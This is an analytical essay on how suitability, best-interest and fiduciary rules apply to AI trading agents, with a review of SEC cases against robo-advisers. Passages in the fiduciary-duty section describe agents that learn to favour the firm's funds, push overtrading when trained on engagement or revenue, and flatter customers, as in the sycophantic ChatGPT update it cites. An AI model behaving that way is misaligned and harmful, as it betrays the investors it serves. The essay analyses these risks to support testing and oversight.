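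Suppose an agent has an average of $10,000 to invest, and in a year it buys $90,000 of securities and sells $90,000. Its turnover rate is 9, well above the warning level. If every purchase and sale costs 0.1 per cent, as it might in heavily traded shares, the total cost is 0.1 per cent of $180,000, or $180. The cost ratio is 1.8 per cent, less than a tenth of the warning level. In thinly traded options, where each trade might cost 2 per cent, the same activity would cost $3,600, and the customer would have to earn 36 per cent a year to break even.

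When purchases equal sales, the cost ratio is twice the turnover rate multiplied by the cost of each trade as a percentage of its value. FINRA's two warning levels, a turnover rate of 6 and a cost ratio of 20 per cent, therefore match only when each trade costs about 1.7 per cent. The court and SEC decisions FINRA cites for these levels date from 1980 to 2002, when a broker's commission could easily be that large. At 0.1 per cent a trade, an agent could replace the whole account 100 times a year, or about every two and a half trading days, before the cost ratio reached 20 per cent.

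In FINRA's first case under Regulation Best Interest, a human broker recommended more than 350 trades to a 63-year-old whose account averaged less than $30,000, according to Ascensus' *FINRA Issues First Reg BI Enforcement Action*. The trades cost the customer over $54,000, or about $150 each, and the annual cost ratio was more than 158 per cent. An AI agent at a commission-free broker could place as many orders in ordinary shares for a small fraction of that amount.

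A high turnover rate alone does not prove excessive trading. FINRA cites a 1989 decision that a rate of 9.6 was not excessive for customers who wanted to speculate and could afford the losses, while a rate as low as 2.1 has counted against a broker with conservative customers. A customer who asked for moderate risk could reasonably argue that a rate of 9 was excessive, particularly if the agent kept selling one holding to buy another and then sold that one too. FINRA calls this pattern a "hallmark" of excessive trading. But the firm could respond that a year of this trading had cost only $180.

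The cost ratio may also leave out some of an agent's costs. A $30-a-month options feed comes to $360 a year, or 3.6 per cent of the account, which is twice the cost of the share trading. According to Roberts, Robinhood also charges for the AI models, except for a basic one that is free until the end of 2026. It is uncertain whether regulators would count as "other expenses" either these fees or the gap between buying and selling prices, which can be the largest cost in thinly traded options but does not necessarily go to the broker.

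The customer's main problem would not have shown up in either figure. The account fell by $1,800 in one month, ten times the yearly trading cost in the cheaper example. An agent could have caused most of that loss with three purchases of chip makers' shares. The customer-specific test covers that kind of harm, but it has no numerical warning level.

### When the customer brings the agent

Neither Rule 2111 nor Regulation Best Interest applies to trades the broker did not recommend, however high the turnover. A broker can usually say that it did not recommend an outside agent's trades. FINRA quotes a 1945 SEC decision that a broker "cannot be held guilty of overtrading" when the customer starts the transactions.

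Robinhood warns in *Trading with your agent*, its help page about outside agents, that it does not guarantee the "suitability of any agent output". Foster and Sherman (2026) drew the SEC's attention to such disclaimers in their June letter. A broker cannot disclaim its responsibilities under the suitability rule, but it has those responsibilities only when it makes a recommendation.

In June, Robinhood's help page listed ten functions that an outside agent could use, such as viewing holdings, checking prices and placing orders. None of the descriptions mentioned the customer's goals or risk tolerance. The broker may know the customer's age and income, but it has no duty to compare the orders with that information.

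One function lets the agent simulate an order and receive warnings before placing it. A broker could use this to warn that an order would put 70 per cent of the account in one industry. A factual warning like that is unlikely to count as a recommendation, but suggesting a better fund probably would, so a cautious broker has a reason to give only the warning.

FINRA scrutinizes AI agents in its newest oversight report and wants brokers to tighten their AI controls in 2027 (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 7 December). Such reports can influence how brokers manage their connections to outside agents, but they cannot turn a customer's own trade into a broker's recommendation.

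### The tests in the EU and the UK

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, has separate tests for suitability and appropriateness. The UK kept versions of both after leaving the EU. For suitability, a firm must find out about the customer's knowledge and experience, finances (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). If it cannot get this information, it must not make the recommendation. The appropriateness test covers only knowledge and experience. If the customer falls short, the firm warns them, but they can usually go ahead anyway.

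| What the firm does | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an investment | Regulation Best Interest for a broker, fiduciary duty for an adviser | Suitability |
| Trades at its own discretion | Usually fiduciary duty | Suitability |
| Only carries out an order for a listed share | No test of fit | Usually no test, if the customer asked for the trade |
| Only carries out an order for an option | Approval of the account for options trading | Appropriateness |

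In the EU and the UK, a firm that manages a portfolio must ensure suitability whether or not it recommends anything. If a firm's agent trades at its discretion, the duty therefore applies even if the conversation contains no recommendation. Firms that advise or manage must also compare the costs and benefits before switching a customer between investments, and be able to show that the benefits are greater. This requirement would deal with low-cost but pointless trading better than a 20 per cent cost ratio, because even $180 in costs would need some benefit to justify it.

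A customer who brings an outside agent gets little more protection than in the United States. The firm normally doesn't have to test customers who order ordinary shares. For options, it checks whether the customer understands the risks, even though the agent will choose the trades. An experienced customer could pass this test and then connect an agent that chooses trades very badly.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, applied these rules to AI in May 2024. ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) states that a firm's management is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. It calls for firms to take particular care over suitability when they use AI to advise customers or manage their portfolios. Firms should test the results for accuracy and fairness, and run periodic stress tests of how the AI performs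 in extreme market conditions. A stress test of an agent might simulate a 30 per cent fall in shares to see whether the agent sells everything, buys more or keeps to the customer's limits.

ESMA also expects firms to record how they use AI, including the decision-making process, data sources, algorithms and any later changes. An agent's records would presumably need to include the customer's instruction, the model version and the news the agent had read before each trade. Firms must also control staff use of outside tools such as ChatGPT, including tools that managers never approved. But the statement is initial guidance for firms that use AI themselves. It does not cover customers who connect their own agents, or explain when a firm may infer a customer's objectives from conversation.

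### A conversation instead of a form

Several of the faults that FINRA found in 2016 come from the questionnaire. An agent can ask what a customer meant by a strange answer, which a form with twelve fixed questions cannot do. It can also ask about credit card debt before suggesting any investment. If it has access to the customer's past orders, it may be able to see whether they sold during the last crash, which is probably better evidence than a guess about how they would behave in the next one. By learning more about the customer in these ways, an agent could do better than a form at the customer-specific test.

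Knowing the customer is only half of the suitability test. In Cerulli's comparison, seven robo-advisers recommended different allocations to shares for the same imaginary 27-year-old. More facts about the customer might not have made the recommendations match, because the robo-advisers also used different investment methods and assumptions.

The way someone asks about risk can also change the answer. A firm can check the wording of a form once and use it for everybody. But if an agent asks about risk after spending an hour discussing chip makers with an enthusiastic customer, the customer may give a bolder answer than they would have the day before. FINRA warns that brokers may not be able to rely on answers to confusing or misleading questions, and with an agent the firm might have to read the transcript to discover a problem.

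A longer conversation also gives the firm more to take into account. If the customer mentions in March that they may lose their job, and the agent recommends risky shares in July, the remark could be evidence against the firm. It is unclear whether something said months earlier, perhaps in a question about tax, counts as information disclosed "in connection with" the recommendation. A firm that keeps transcripts would be wise to assume it does.

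A firm could keep much of the benefit by using the conversation to produce a short written profile, which the customer then corrects or confirms. The profile might record that the customer needs the money in three years, wants a warning if the account falls by $1,000 and will accept no more than 20 per cent in any one industry. Ordinary software could then enforce the industry limit whatever the agent decided, and an examiner could compare the trades with the profile. The firm would still have to make sure that the agent asked about what mattered and that customers read the profile before confirming it.

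## Fiduciary duty

An adviser can give suitable advice and still breach its fiduciary duty. For example, if two funds are equally suitable for a customer's $10,000, an adviser breaches its duty of loyalty by recommending the one that pays it a fee without telling the customer about the fee. The duty also covers the whole relationship, including months when the adviser recommends nothing. It applies to investment advisers such as Coinbase Advisors. It would apply to Robinhood for its in-app agent only if the law also treated Robinhood as an adviser.

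### Section 206 and *Capital Gains*

The duty rests on section 206 of the Investment Advisers Act, which bans fraud by advisers but never uses the word "fiduciary". Its first paragraph forbids schemes to defraud a client, and its second forbids any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. The third requires an adviser that trades with a client from its own account to disclose this in writing and get the client's consent, and the fourth lets the SEC write rules against other deceptive practices. Section 206 applies to every investment adviser, registered or not. If the developer of an outside agent meets the definition of an adviser, it owes the duty even if it does not consider itself a financial company.

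The Supreme Court read a fiduciary duty into those words in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). Capital Gains sold a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, it bought shares, recommended them soon afterwards as long-term investments, and sold its own at a profit once the recommendation had pushed up the price. The lower courts refused to stop this because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm subscribers or that they had lost money. The Supreme Court held that the SEC needed to show neither, because Congress had wanted to eliminate, or at least expose, every conflict that might incline an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that was not disinterested.

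Courts have since held that an adviser can violate the second paragraph through negligence, but that violating the first requires intent or recklessness. A case about an AI agent will probably depend on whether the firm took reasonable care, unless someone deliberately tuned the agent to cheat customers.

The SEC will probably also be the one to bring the case. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients cannot sue for damages under section 206. They can ask a court to void an unlawful advisory contract and order the adviser to refund what they paid, but not what they lost on the investments. A customer whose account fell by $1,800 might recover a 1.5 per cent annual fee of $150, or nothing if the service was free. Customers may be able to recover more under state law or in arbitration.

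### The duty of care

The SEC summarised half a century of cases in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), which divides the duty of care into three parts.

An adviser must give advice in the client's best interest. For a retail client, this means making a reasonable inquiry into much the same facts that a broker collects for an investment profile, and updating them as the client's life changes. The adviser must also investigate the investment well enough that its advice does not rest on materially wrong or incomplete information. This is hard for a language model, which can misstate a fund's fees or a company's debts without any sign of uncertainty. If a firm's agent bought shares because of an invented figure, the firm would need to show that it had a reasonable way to catch such errors, such as ordinary software that compares each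 figure with a data feed before the order is sent.

The second part, best execution, applies when the adviser chooses which broker carries out the trades. The adviser must seek the most favourable total cost or proceeds for the client in the circumstances and periodically review the results. Timing can affect the total as much as the broker's charges. Suppose buyers are offering $9.90 for a share overnight and sellers want $10.10. An agent that buys at once pays 1 per cent more than the midpoint, while one that waits until morning may avoid almost all of that extra cost. An adviser that lets its agent trade at any hour should probably check how the time of trading affects the client's costs.

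The third part, monitoring, depends on what the client has hired the adviser to do. An adviser that charges an annual percentage fee for ongoing service must monitor extensively, while one that sells a single financial plan for a fixed fee may not have to monitor at all. Some products need closer attention. The SEC expects daily monitoring if an adviser puts a retail client into leveraged exchange-traded funds, which magnify each day's market moves. An agent can check an account every day at low cost, but somebody at the firm has to check the agent as well.

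An adviser and client can agree to narrow the service. Coinbase Advisors, for example, tells clients that it does not monitor their accounts. Under the 2019 interpretation, an adviser and client can also agree that the adviser will vote the client's shares at company meetings (proxy voting) "only in limited circumstances or not at all", as the law firm Dechert noted. They cannot agree that the adviser is not a fiduciary, or that the client waives all conflicts of interest in advance. The SEC also doubted that an adviser could ever lawfully limit its liability through a contract term that might mislead a retail client into giving up legal rights.

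### The duty of loyalty

Loyalty means an adviser must not put its own interests ahead of the client's. It must fully and fairly disclose every material fact about the relationship, including its conflicts of interest, and obtain the client's informed consent to those conflicts.

The SEC expects advisers to disclose a conflict in enough detail for a client to understand it and decide whether to accept it. Disclosure is inadequate if an adviser says it "may" have a conflict when it already has one, or uses "may" to introduce a long list of remote possibilities that hides the real conflicts. In the best-known failure, Schwab did not tell customers of its robo-adviser how the group made money from the cash in their portfolios.

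Informed consent need not be in writing, and a client can give it by staying with the adviser after reading the disclosure. The adviser does not have to establish that each client understood the disclosure, but it cannot rely on consent when it knows, or should know, that a client did not. If a conflict is too complicated to explain, the SEC expects the adviser to eliminate it, or to reduce it until the conflict can be explained.

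### Why the firm owes the duty

The firm owes all of these fiduciary duties, because only a legal person can owe a duty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which US courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. This holds even when a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected.

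Practical reasons also support the rule. Software cannot pay a fine or lose a career. If a firm could pass its duty to its software, it would have less reason to test the software, and the customer would have nobody to claim from. With a human adviser, both the firm and the employee can face penalties, and the employee has a personal reason to refuse a bad instruction. An AI agent may also refuse some instructions, but only to the extent that its developer has trained it to.

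Some advisers have tried to outsource part of the duty before. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, describes how advisers hired specialist firms to recommend how to vote clients' shares. SEC staff letters suggested that this could deal with an adviser's own conflicts of interest. Advisers came to treat the practice as a safe harbour, a way to be sure of complying, and a few specialist firms gained great influence over American companies. Daly accepted that the SEC had contributed to the problem. An adviser that buys its agent from one of a handful of AI companies could similarly assume that a well-known model must be good enough.

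### What carries over from the 2017 guidance

SEC staff applied fiduciary duty to automated advice in *Robo-Advisers*, a guidance update of February 2017. The update covered client questionnaires, disclosure and firms' compliance programmes.

The staff suggested that a robo-adviser tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts, and explain what the algorithm does and the assumptions behind it. The firm should disclose if the algorithm might trade more often than a client expects or might not respond to a sudden market change. It should also explain how involved people are, when they would override the algorithm, and whether an outside company that built or owns the software creates any conflicts of interest.

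An adviser that uses an agent can follow most of this with few changes. It can name the model's developer, explain who reviews the trades, and describe what would make the firm switch the agent off. Describing what the agent does is harder. The adviser can state the limits it has set, but within those limits it can only report how the agent has usually behaved.

The compliance advice applies better, and all of it makes sense for an AI agent. Staff recommended testing the code before launch, monitoring its performance afterwards, overseeing any outside company that supplies the software, and telling clients about code changes that could materially affect their portfolios. But in 2017 the firm or its supplier normally knew what a code change would do because someone had written it for a purpose, whereas even the developer of a language model learns the effects of retraining partly by testing.

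### Conflicts that the adviser does not know about

An adviser cannot disclose a conflict that it has not noticed. A firm may know that its affiliate earns money from a fund without knowing that its AI agent favours that fund.

Testing can reveal some of this. Suppose Fund A pays the affiliate 0.25 per cent a year, and Fund B is nearly identical but pays nothing. The firm gives its agent 1,000 invented customers, and the agent picks Fund A for 600 of them. Fund A may simply be better known, so the firm repeats the test with the agent's information edited to show Fund B making the payment instead. This time the agent picks Fund A for only 450 customers. A drop of 15 percentage points is far too large to be chance, so the agent is responding to the payment.

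This test works only if the agent reads about the payment while choosing. If the agent learned to prefer Fund A during training, editing the information won't change its choice, and the firm has to compare the agent's choices with those of a model trained on different data or of independent advisers. A firm that rents its model from another company may not be able to make the comparison with a differently trained model.

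An agent can be biased without the adviser having a conflict of interest. For example, it might favour a large fund company because its training data mentions that company often, even though the company pays the adviser nothing. The adviser then has no interest to disclose, but it may breach its duty of care if the agent keeps choosing expensive funds. The model's developer might also have conflicts, for instance through advertising or a partnership with a broker. SEC staff told robo-advisers in 2017 to disclose conflicts of that sort, and an adviser can only do so if it asks the developer about them.

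Almazora (2026) reported in *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* that 85 per cent of firms in an industry survey called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 percentage points from 2025.

A firm's liability for an undetected conflict depends on whether the firm should have found it. Negligence is enough to violate section 206, so a firm that never ran a simple test like the one with the two funds would have a weak defense. If no reasonable test would have caught the bias, the firm may not have breached its duty, even though its customers still paid too much.

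### Training on engagement or revenue

An agent can also come to favour the firm because of how the firm measures success, even if nobody there wants customers to overtrade. Suppose a company tests two versions of its agent. One proposes a single trade a month, and customers open the app five times. The other proposes ten trades, and they open it twenty times. If the developers keep whichever version brings customers back more often, they keep the second, and repeating the test pushes the agent towards still more trading. If each trade is worth $1,000 and costs 0.1 per cent, the nine extra trades cost each customer $9 a month, or $108 a year, which is about 1 per cent of a $10,000 account.

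Customers' ratings are a less obvious source of trouble, because people may rate flattering advice highly. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 after the model became too eager to agree with users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. An investment agent with the same fault might praise a customer's plan to put everything into chip makers. That would be poor advice, and it would also benefit the firm if happy customers traded more.

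*Capital Gains* concerned a newsletter, but its reasoning also fits a firm that trains its agent on revenue. The Court was concerned with an adviser's incentives, whether or not the adviser knowingly acted on them. The firm may not know what its agent has learned, but it knows what it rewarded and can disclose that. This disclosure may not be enough, because a customer who reads "We train our agent partly on trading revenue" cannot tell whether the effect is one extra trade a year or a hundred. If the firm cannot tell either, the 2019 interpretation points towards removing revenue from the training.

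### Consent after an update

A customer might agree in January to let an agent buy and sell index funds, and the agent might trade about once a month. In March the developer replaces the model. The customer's instruction and the firm's limits have not changed, but the agent now buys shares in individual companies every week. The consent the customer gave in January hardly covers these trades.

Under the 2017 guidance, the firm should tell clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios. To do so, it must know about the change and be able to judge its effect. Some AI companies let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time, so a careful firm can test the new version on old cases before switching. If the share of single-company purchases rises from 2 per cent to 40 per cent in those tests, the firm can tell its clients about that specific change.

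If a firm asks for consent every time its model changes, and the model changes every month, customers will get twelve notices a year and soon stop reading them. The model may also change again before customers respond. OpenAI, for example, began to reverse its flattering update within days. It may be better for the customer to consent to limits on the agent's behaviour, such as a maximum number of trades a month and a ban on single shares, that apply whichever model the agent uses. The firm would then need to ask again only to loosen a limit. This works well for visible changes, but it does less to protect customers from a new model that stays within every limit and picks funds that are slightly worse for them and slightly better for the firm.

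### The 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics

In July 2023 the SEC voted 3 to 2 to propose a rule to address these problems, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, which would have applied to brokers as well as advisers. It would have covered any technology that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes" when a firm used it in dealing with investors.

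A firm would have had to test the technology for conflicts of interest before launch, before any material change and periodically after that. A conflict would have existed if the technology took the firm's own interest into account, even as one factor among many. The firm would then have had to decide whether the conflict put its interest ahead of investors' interests and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosure would not have been enough. An adviser whose agent had learned from trading revenue data could have retrained it without that data, or kept the data and shown that the agent no longer favoured the firm at customers' expense. A firm that could not tell whether a model had conflicts would have had to make the model easier to explain or stop using it in that way.

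The industry objected mainly to how broad the definition was. Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the proposal, pointed out that it could cover a spreadsheet. The definition would also have covered an app that reminded customers to save for retirement, since a firm earns larger fees on larger accounts. The firm could have kept the reminder, because it does not put the firm's interest ahead of the customer's, but would have had to test it and keep records.

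Trade groups such as the Investment Adviser Association also argued that the proposal abandoned the Advisers Act's underlying principle that a client who understands a conflict may accept it. They thought that existing duties covered the harm and that its cost would drive firms away from useful tools.

The objection that the SEC's proposed rule was too broad was strong. The argument that disclosure is enough is weaker for AI agents, because it assumes that the adviser knows its conflict of interest and can describe it. The SEC had proposed that firms identify their conflicts before asking customers to consent to them. A narrower rule could have kept that requirement for systems that learn from a firm's revenue or customers' activity, and exempted spreadsheets.

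On 12 June 2025, the SEC, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal and 13 others without ruling on the objections. It said it did not intend to adopt final rules and would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. A guest writer in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called the plan the closest the SEC had come to formal AI rules for advisers, and thought firms were wrong to see its withdrawal as a reprieve.

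### What the SEC has told advisers since

Daly made AI one of the division's four priorities in December 2025, alongside deregulation, modernisation and "democratization", according to the law firm Proskauer. In a speech on proxy voting the following January, Daly called AI agents a "compelling opportunity" for advisers who have to vote on thousands of company resolutions, but said that they should not replace human judgment, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reported. The day before the speech, JPMorgan's asset and wealth management arm had announced that it would use AI instead of outside proxy advisers for US listed companies, according to ESG Dive. Keeping human judgment in the process may be difficult, because a person asked to approve each of several thousand votes may approve nearly all of them without much thought.

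In February, Daly raised but did not answer the questions that matter most for retail agents. These included whether an AI tool might count as marketing or investment advice, whether it might need registration, and who would be responsible for AI-generated information, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). Tunstall, a lawyer at Cadwalader, noted that Daly asked the industry for comments. The SEC had also not clarified which electronic communications advisers must keep as records, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026). The answer could determine whether a firm has to store every conversation its agent has.

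By October the message was blunter. The SEC's investment management director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). This advice fits the law, since section 206 already applies to agents whether or not the SEC publishes anything about them. It also fits Atkins's statement in May that firms are responsible for telling investors how they use AI tools. But a firm that follows the advice has to work out its own answers to the questions raised in February, and it may learn only from an examiner or an enforcement case that those answers were wrong.

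### Can an automated adviser meet the standard?

Lawyers were debating whether automated advisers could meet fiduciary duties before conversational language models existed. In a 2016 policy statement, the Massachusetts Securities Division, a state regulator, warned that fully automated advisers, as firms then ran them, might be "inherently unable" to carry out a fiduciary's obligations. It argued that these advisers did little to investigate a client's circumstances and gave advice that was barely personal.

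The best argument that an AI agent cannot be a fiduciary is that the role requires close attention to the individual client. A good human adviser notices when a client hesitates over a question or mentions a divorce in passing, and asks about it. Clients cannot put such details on a form if they do not know that they matter. Loyalty also seems to require someone who could be tempted and chooses to resist, which is hard to say of a program.

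In *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (2017), Megan Ji defended automated advisers, arguing that critics were comparing them with an idealised human and that the Advisers Act is flexible enough to cover an adviser that offers a limited service. Compliance with the law also depends on what the firm did, and does not require its software to have good motives.

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive funds in their own portfolios, just as their clients did. Many continued to do so after leaving the industry. They apparently believed in their bad advice, so disclosing their commissions would not have corrected it.

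*Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry* (Baker and Dellaert, 2018) takes a middle position. It argues that a well-designed robo-adviser can be honest and competent and recommend suitable products, but that regulators should not assume this, because the people who design it may do so badly or in their own interest. One faulty algorithm can also harm many customers at once. This scale makes inspection worthwhile, because examining one algorithm shows a regulator how it advises all its customers, whereas examining one human adviser reveals little about the next.

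Agents weaken both sides of the dispute over automated advisers. They can ask about a customer's circumstances, such as a divorce, so the objection that automated advice relies on impersonal forms is much weaker. But the case for automated advisers relied on being able to inspect them, and an agent is harder to inspect than a fixed algorithm. If a firm runs 1,000 realistic tests and finds no disloyal advice, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an agent that advised 200,000 customers once each could still give disloyal advice to up to 600 of them. A large human sales force might well do worse, but a single update could change an agent's behaviour towards all its customers at once.

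The firm owes the duty, so it has to know enough about its agent to meet the standard. It probably can if the agent has narrow limits, runs on a fixed model version and was not trained to generate revenue. It is hard to see how a firm could honestly claim to know enough about an agent that may buy anything and runs on a model that another company can change at will.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) turns the legal duty into a design procedure. The designer studies the setting in which the system will work, identifies the people it is supposed to serve (its principals), and works out their best interests. The designer then builds the system to be loyal to those interests and suitably careful, and auditors can check each step. Benthall and Shekman see this as a partial remedy for weak consent, because customers who cannot understand a complex system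 would rely less on their consent to protect them.

It is hard to identify a retail agent's principals. The customer gives the agent a goal, but the firm writes standing instructions that the customer never sees, and the model's developer has trained it to follow the developer's own rules. If the firm instructs the agent to mention the in-house cash account whenever a customer wants safety, the agent is serving both the firm and the customer. A fiduciary firm would have to decide before launch whether its instruction or the customer's goal prevails when a better account exists elsewhere. The duty of loyalty requires the firm to put the customer's goal first unless the customer has given informed consent to another arrangement.

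## Enforcement against robo-advisers and faulty investment models

The SEC began punishing firms for faulty or misdescribed investment software long before retail customers had AI agents. The ten settlements discussed here date from 2011 to 2025, and the firms neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC relied mainly on section 206 of the Advisers Act.

### Tax-loss harvesting at Wealthfront and Betterment

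Tax-loss harvesting means selling investments that have fallen in value so that the client can use the loss to reduce a tax bill. Suppose a US client bought a share fund for $5,000 and it is now worth $4,000. The software sells it and puts the $4,000 into a similar fund. The client stays invested but has a $1,000 loss to use. If the client made $1,000 on another sale that year and would have paid 15 per cent tax on it, the loss saves $150. Much of this tax is only postponed, because the new fund has a lower purchase price and will produce a larger taxable gain if it recovers. If the client buys the original fund again within 30 days, this is called a wash sale, and the client loses the immediate benefit.

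Wealthfront, a robo-adviser with more than $11 billion in client assets, told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. In *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), the SEC found that the company had not programmed its software to do this. Wash sales could occur when the software rebalanced a portfolio or when a client ordered a trade. Between October 2012 and May 2016, at least 31 per cent of the accounts using its tax-loss harvesting service had wash sales. But these made up about 2.3 per cent of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016, so most clients probably lost little.

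The SEC also objected that Wealthfront had paid bloggers about $97,000 for referring clients, without the required disclosures, and had retweeted praise from its own employees and investors. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty and had to send every client a copy of the order, but did not have to compensate them. The SEC (2018) announced this case and one against a smaller firm, Hedgeable, as its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers. Its examination staff helped with both investigations.

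Betterment's tax-loss harvesting service had several faults, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023). In January 2016 the company began checking each account every other trading day instead of every day, because of limits on how much it could trade. Some of its marketing still promised daily checks until April 2019. Suppose a fund bought for $5,000 fell to $4,000 on Tuesday and recovered to $4,800 on Wednesday. A check on Tuesday could capture a $1,000 loss, but an account checked only on Monday and Wednesday could capture at most $200.

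Betterment also restricted harvesting for clients who combined its portfolio with one designed by another manager. This was a sensible way to avoid wash sales, but the company did not tell those clients that they might benefit less from the service. Separately, two coding errors turned harvesting off for about 760 accounts whose owners had turned it on.

The less frequent checks cost about 25,000 clients $1.9 million in potential tax benefits, or $76 each on average. The coding errors affected far fewer accounts but cost at least 700 of them about $1.1 million in total, or nearly $1,600 each. Each error lasted more than two and a half years, and Betterment learned of them only because a client asked about one and an outside investment adviser asked about the other. Clients can easily miss this kind of fault because account statements don't show trades that never happened.

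In 2017 Betterment adopted a policy that its compliance staff should check whether software changes had made its disclosures inaccurate. But until 2021 it lacked adequate procedures to ensure that its engineers told compliance staff about them. It also changed its client contract without notice, including in July 2018, when it added a disclaimer of liability for missed tax-loss harvests.

Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty into a fund for affected clients. The SEC estimated that these clients had lost about $4 million in tax benefits. According to PLANADVISER, Betterment responded that the problems involved less than 1 per cent of the losses it had harvested since 2014, and that it expected the median payout to be under $100.

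### Cash and rebalancing at Schwab and Wahed

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios charged no advisory fee, but its portfolios held part of each client's money in cash. Suppose a client has $10,000 in such a portfolio, including $1,500 in cash. If cash pays 0.5 per cent a year and short-term bonds pay 3 per cent, the $1,500 earns $7.50 a year instead of $45. The client gives up $37.50, equivalent to an annual fee of 0.375 per cent on the whole portfolio. If an affiliated bank lends the same cash at 3 per cent, it keeps $37.50 before its own costs.

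Three Schwab subsidiaries told robo-adviser clients that a "disciplined" method of building portfolios determined how much cash their portfolios held. The subsidiaries' own analyses showed that this much cash would make clients less money under most market conditions, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said the amount really depended on "how much money the company wanted to make", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*.

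Schwab agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, consisting of a $135 million penalty and $52 million in repaid profits and interest. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022), Schwab said the SEC had acknowledged that the company "addressed these matters years ago".

Wahed, a robo-adviser whose investments are meant to comply with Islamic law, promised to rebalance clients' portfolios periodically. The SEC found that it did not rebalance them from at least September 2018 to July 2019 and had no policy for doing so (*In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC*, 2022). Rebalancing is one of the main services covered by a robo-adviser's fee, which at Wahed was 0.79 per cent a year for smaller accounts.

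Wahed had also advertised two proprietary funds that did not exist. In July 2019 it launched a fund of its own and moved more than $13 million of clients' money into it. Wahed did not first tell clients that it would earn extra fees from some of their accounts, or that their money would make the new fund more attractive to other investors. According to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Robo-Adviser Sanctioned for Compliance Failures, Non-Adherence to Investment Process* (2022), Wahed agreed to pay a $300,000 penalty and hire an independent compliance consultant.

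### False claims about performance and AI

Hedgeable advertised that its clients had earned 4.2 per cent a year in 2014 and 2015, while two competing robo-advisers had lost 0.53 per cent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) sets out what was wrong with this comparison. Hedgeable had counted only accounts that stayed invested for a full calendar year (22 in 2014 and 38 in 2015) and had left out 1,104 others. Clients who stay are likely to be those whose investments did well. Hedgeable had also guessed at its competitors' results from their websites, and it had presented two-year totals as annual rates, so even the clients it counted had earned only about 2.1 per cent a year.

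Hedgeable's compliance officer did not know that the company's social media posts counted as marketing, and so had not reviewed them. Hedgeable paid an $80,000 penalty, about 0.1 per cent of the $81 million it managed. Wealthfront's penalty was about 0.002 per cent of its client assets.

A firm that advertises its AI agent's results could easily make Hedgeable's mistake. Customers whose agents lose money early may close their accounts, and an average of the accounts still open would leave out those losses.

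In March 2024 the SEC settled with two advisers over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia told clients that it used their spending and social media data to help its AI choose investments, but it did not. It continued to make false claims after admitting this to SEC examiners in 2021. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000.

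These two firms exaggerated what their AI did. A company that offers a real agent may be tempted to understate the agent's role, for example by telling customers that they make every investment decision themselves. That could also be misleading if the agent chooses what to buy and when to sell.

### Errors in investment models

AXA Rosenberg managed institutions' money with a model that picked investments largely without human involvement. One component evaluated companies, another measured risks, and an "optimizer" balanced the two and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk component, and the programmers who linked it to the optimizer made a mistake with units, as the SEC explained in *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011).

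Some risk figures reached the optimizer as decimals and others as percentages, so a risk of 5 per cent might arrive as 0.05 or as 5. Because the figures were not converted to the same scale, the optimizer treated the first as a hundredth of the second and gave far too little weight to some risks, including the risk of having too much money in one industry. The firm's simulations before launch missed the error, and nobody independent had checked the programmers' work.

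An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told staff to keep quiet about it and not to fix it yet, according to the SEC (2011). Clients were already complaining that they had too much money in certain industries, and the firm blamed their poor results on market volatility. It corrected the error between September and November, but did not tell clients until April 2010, after SEC examiners had arrived for an inspection.

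The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The firm repaid the full amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg personally paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry, and the firm settled a separate lawsuit over the error for $65 million, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011). In *AXA Rosenberg*, the SEC described its actions as the first it had brought over errors in a quantitative investment model.

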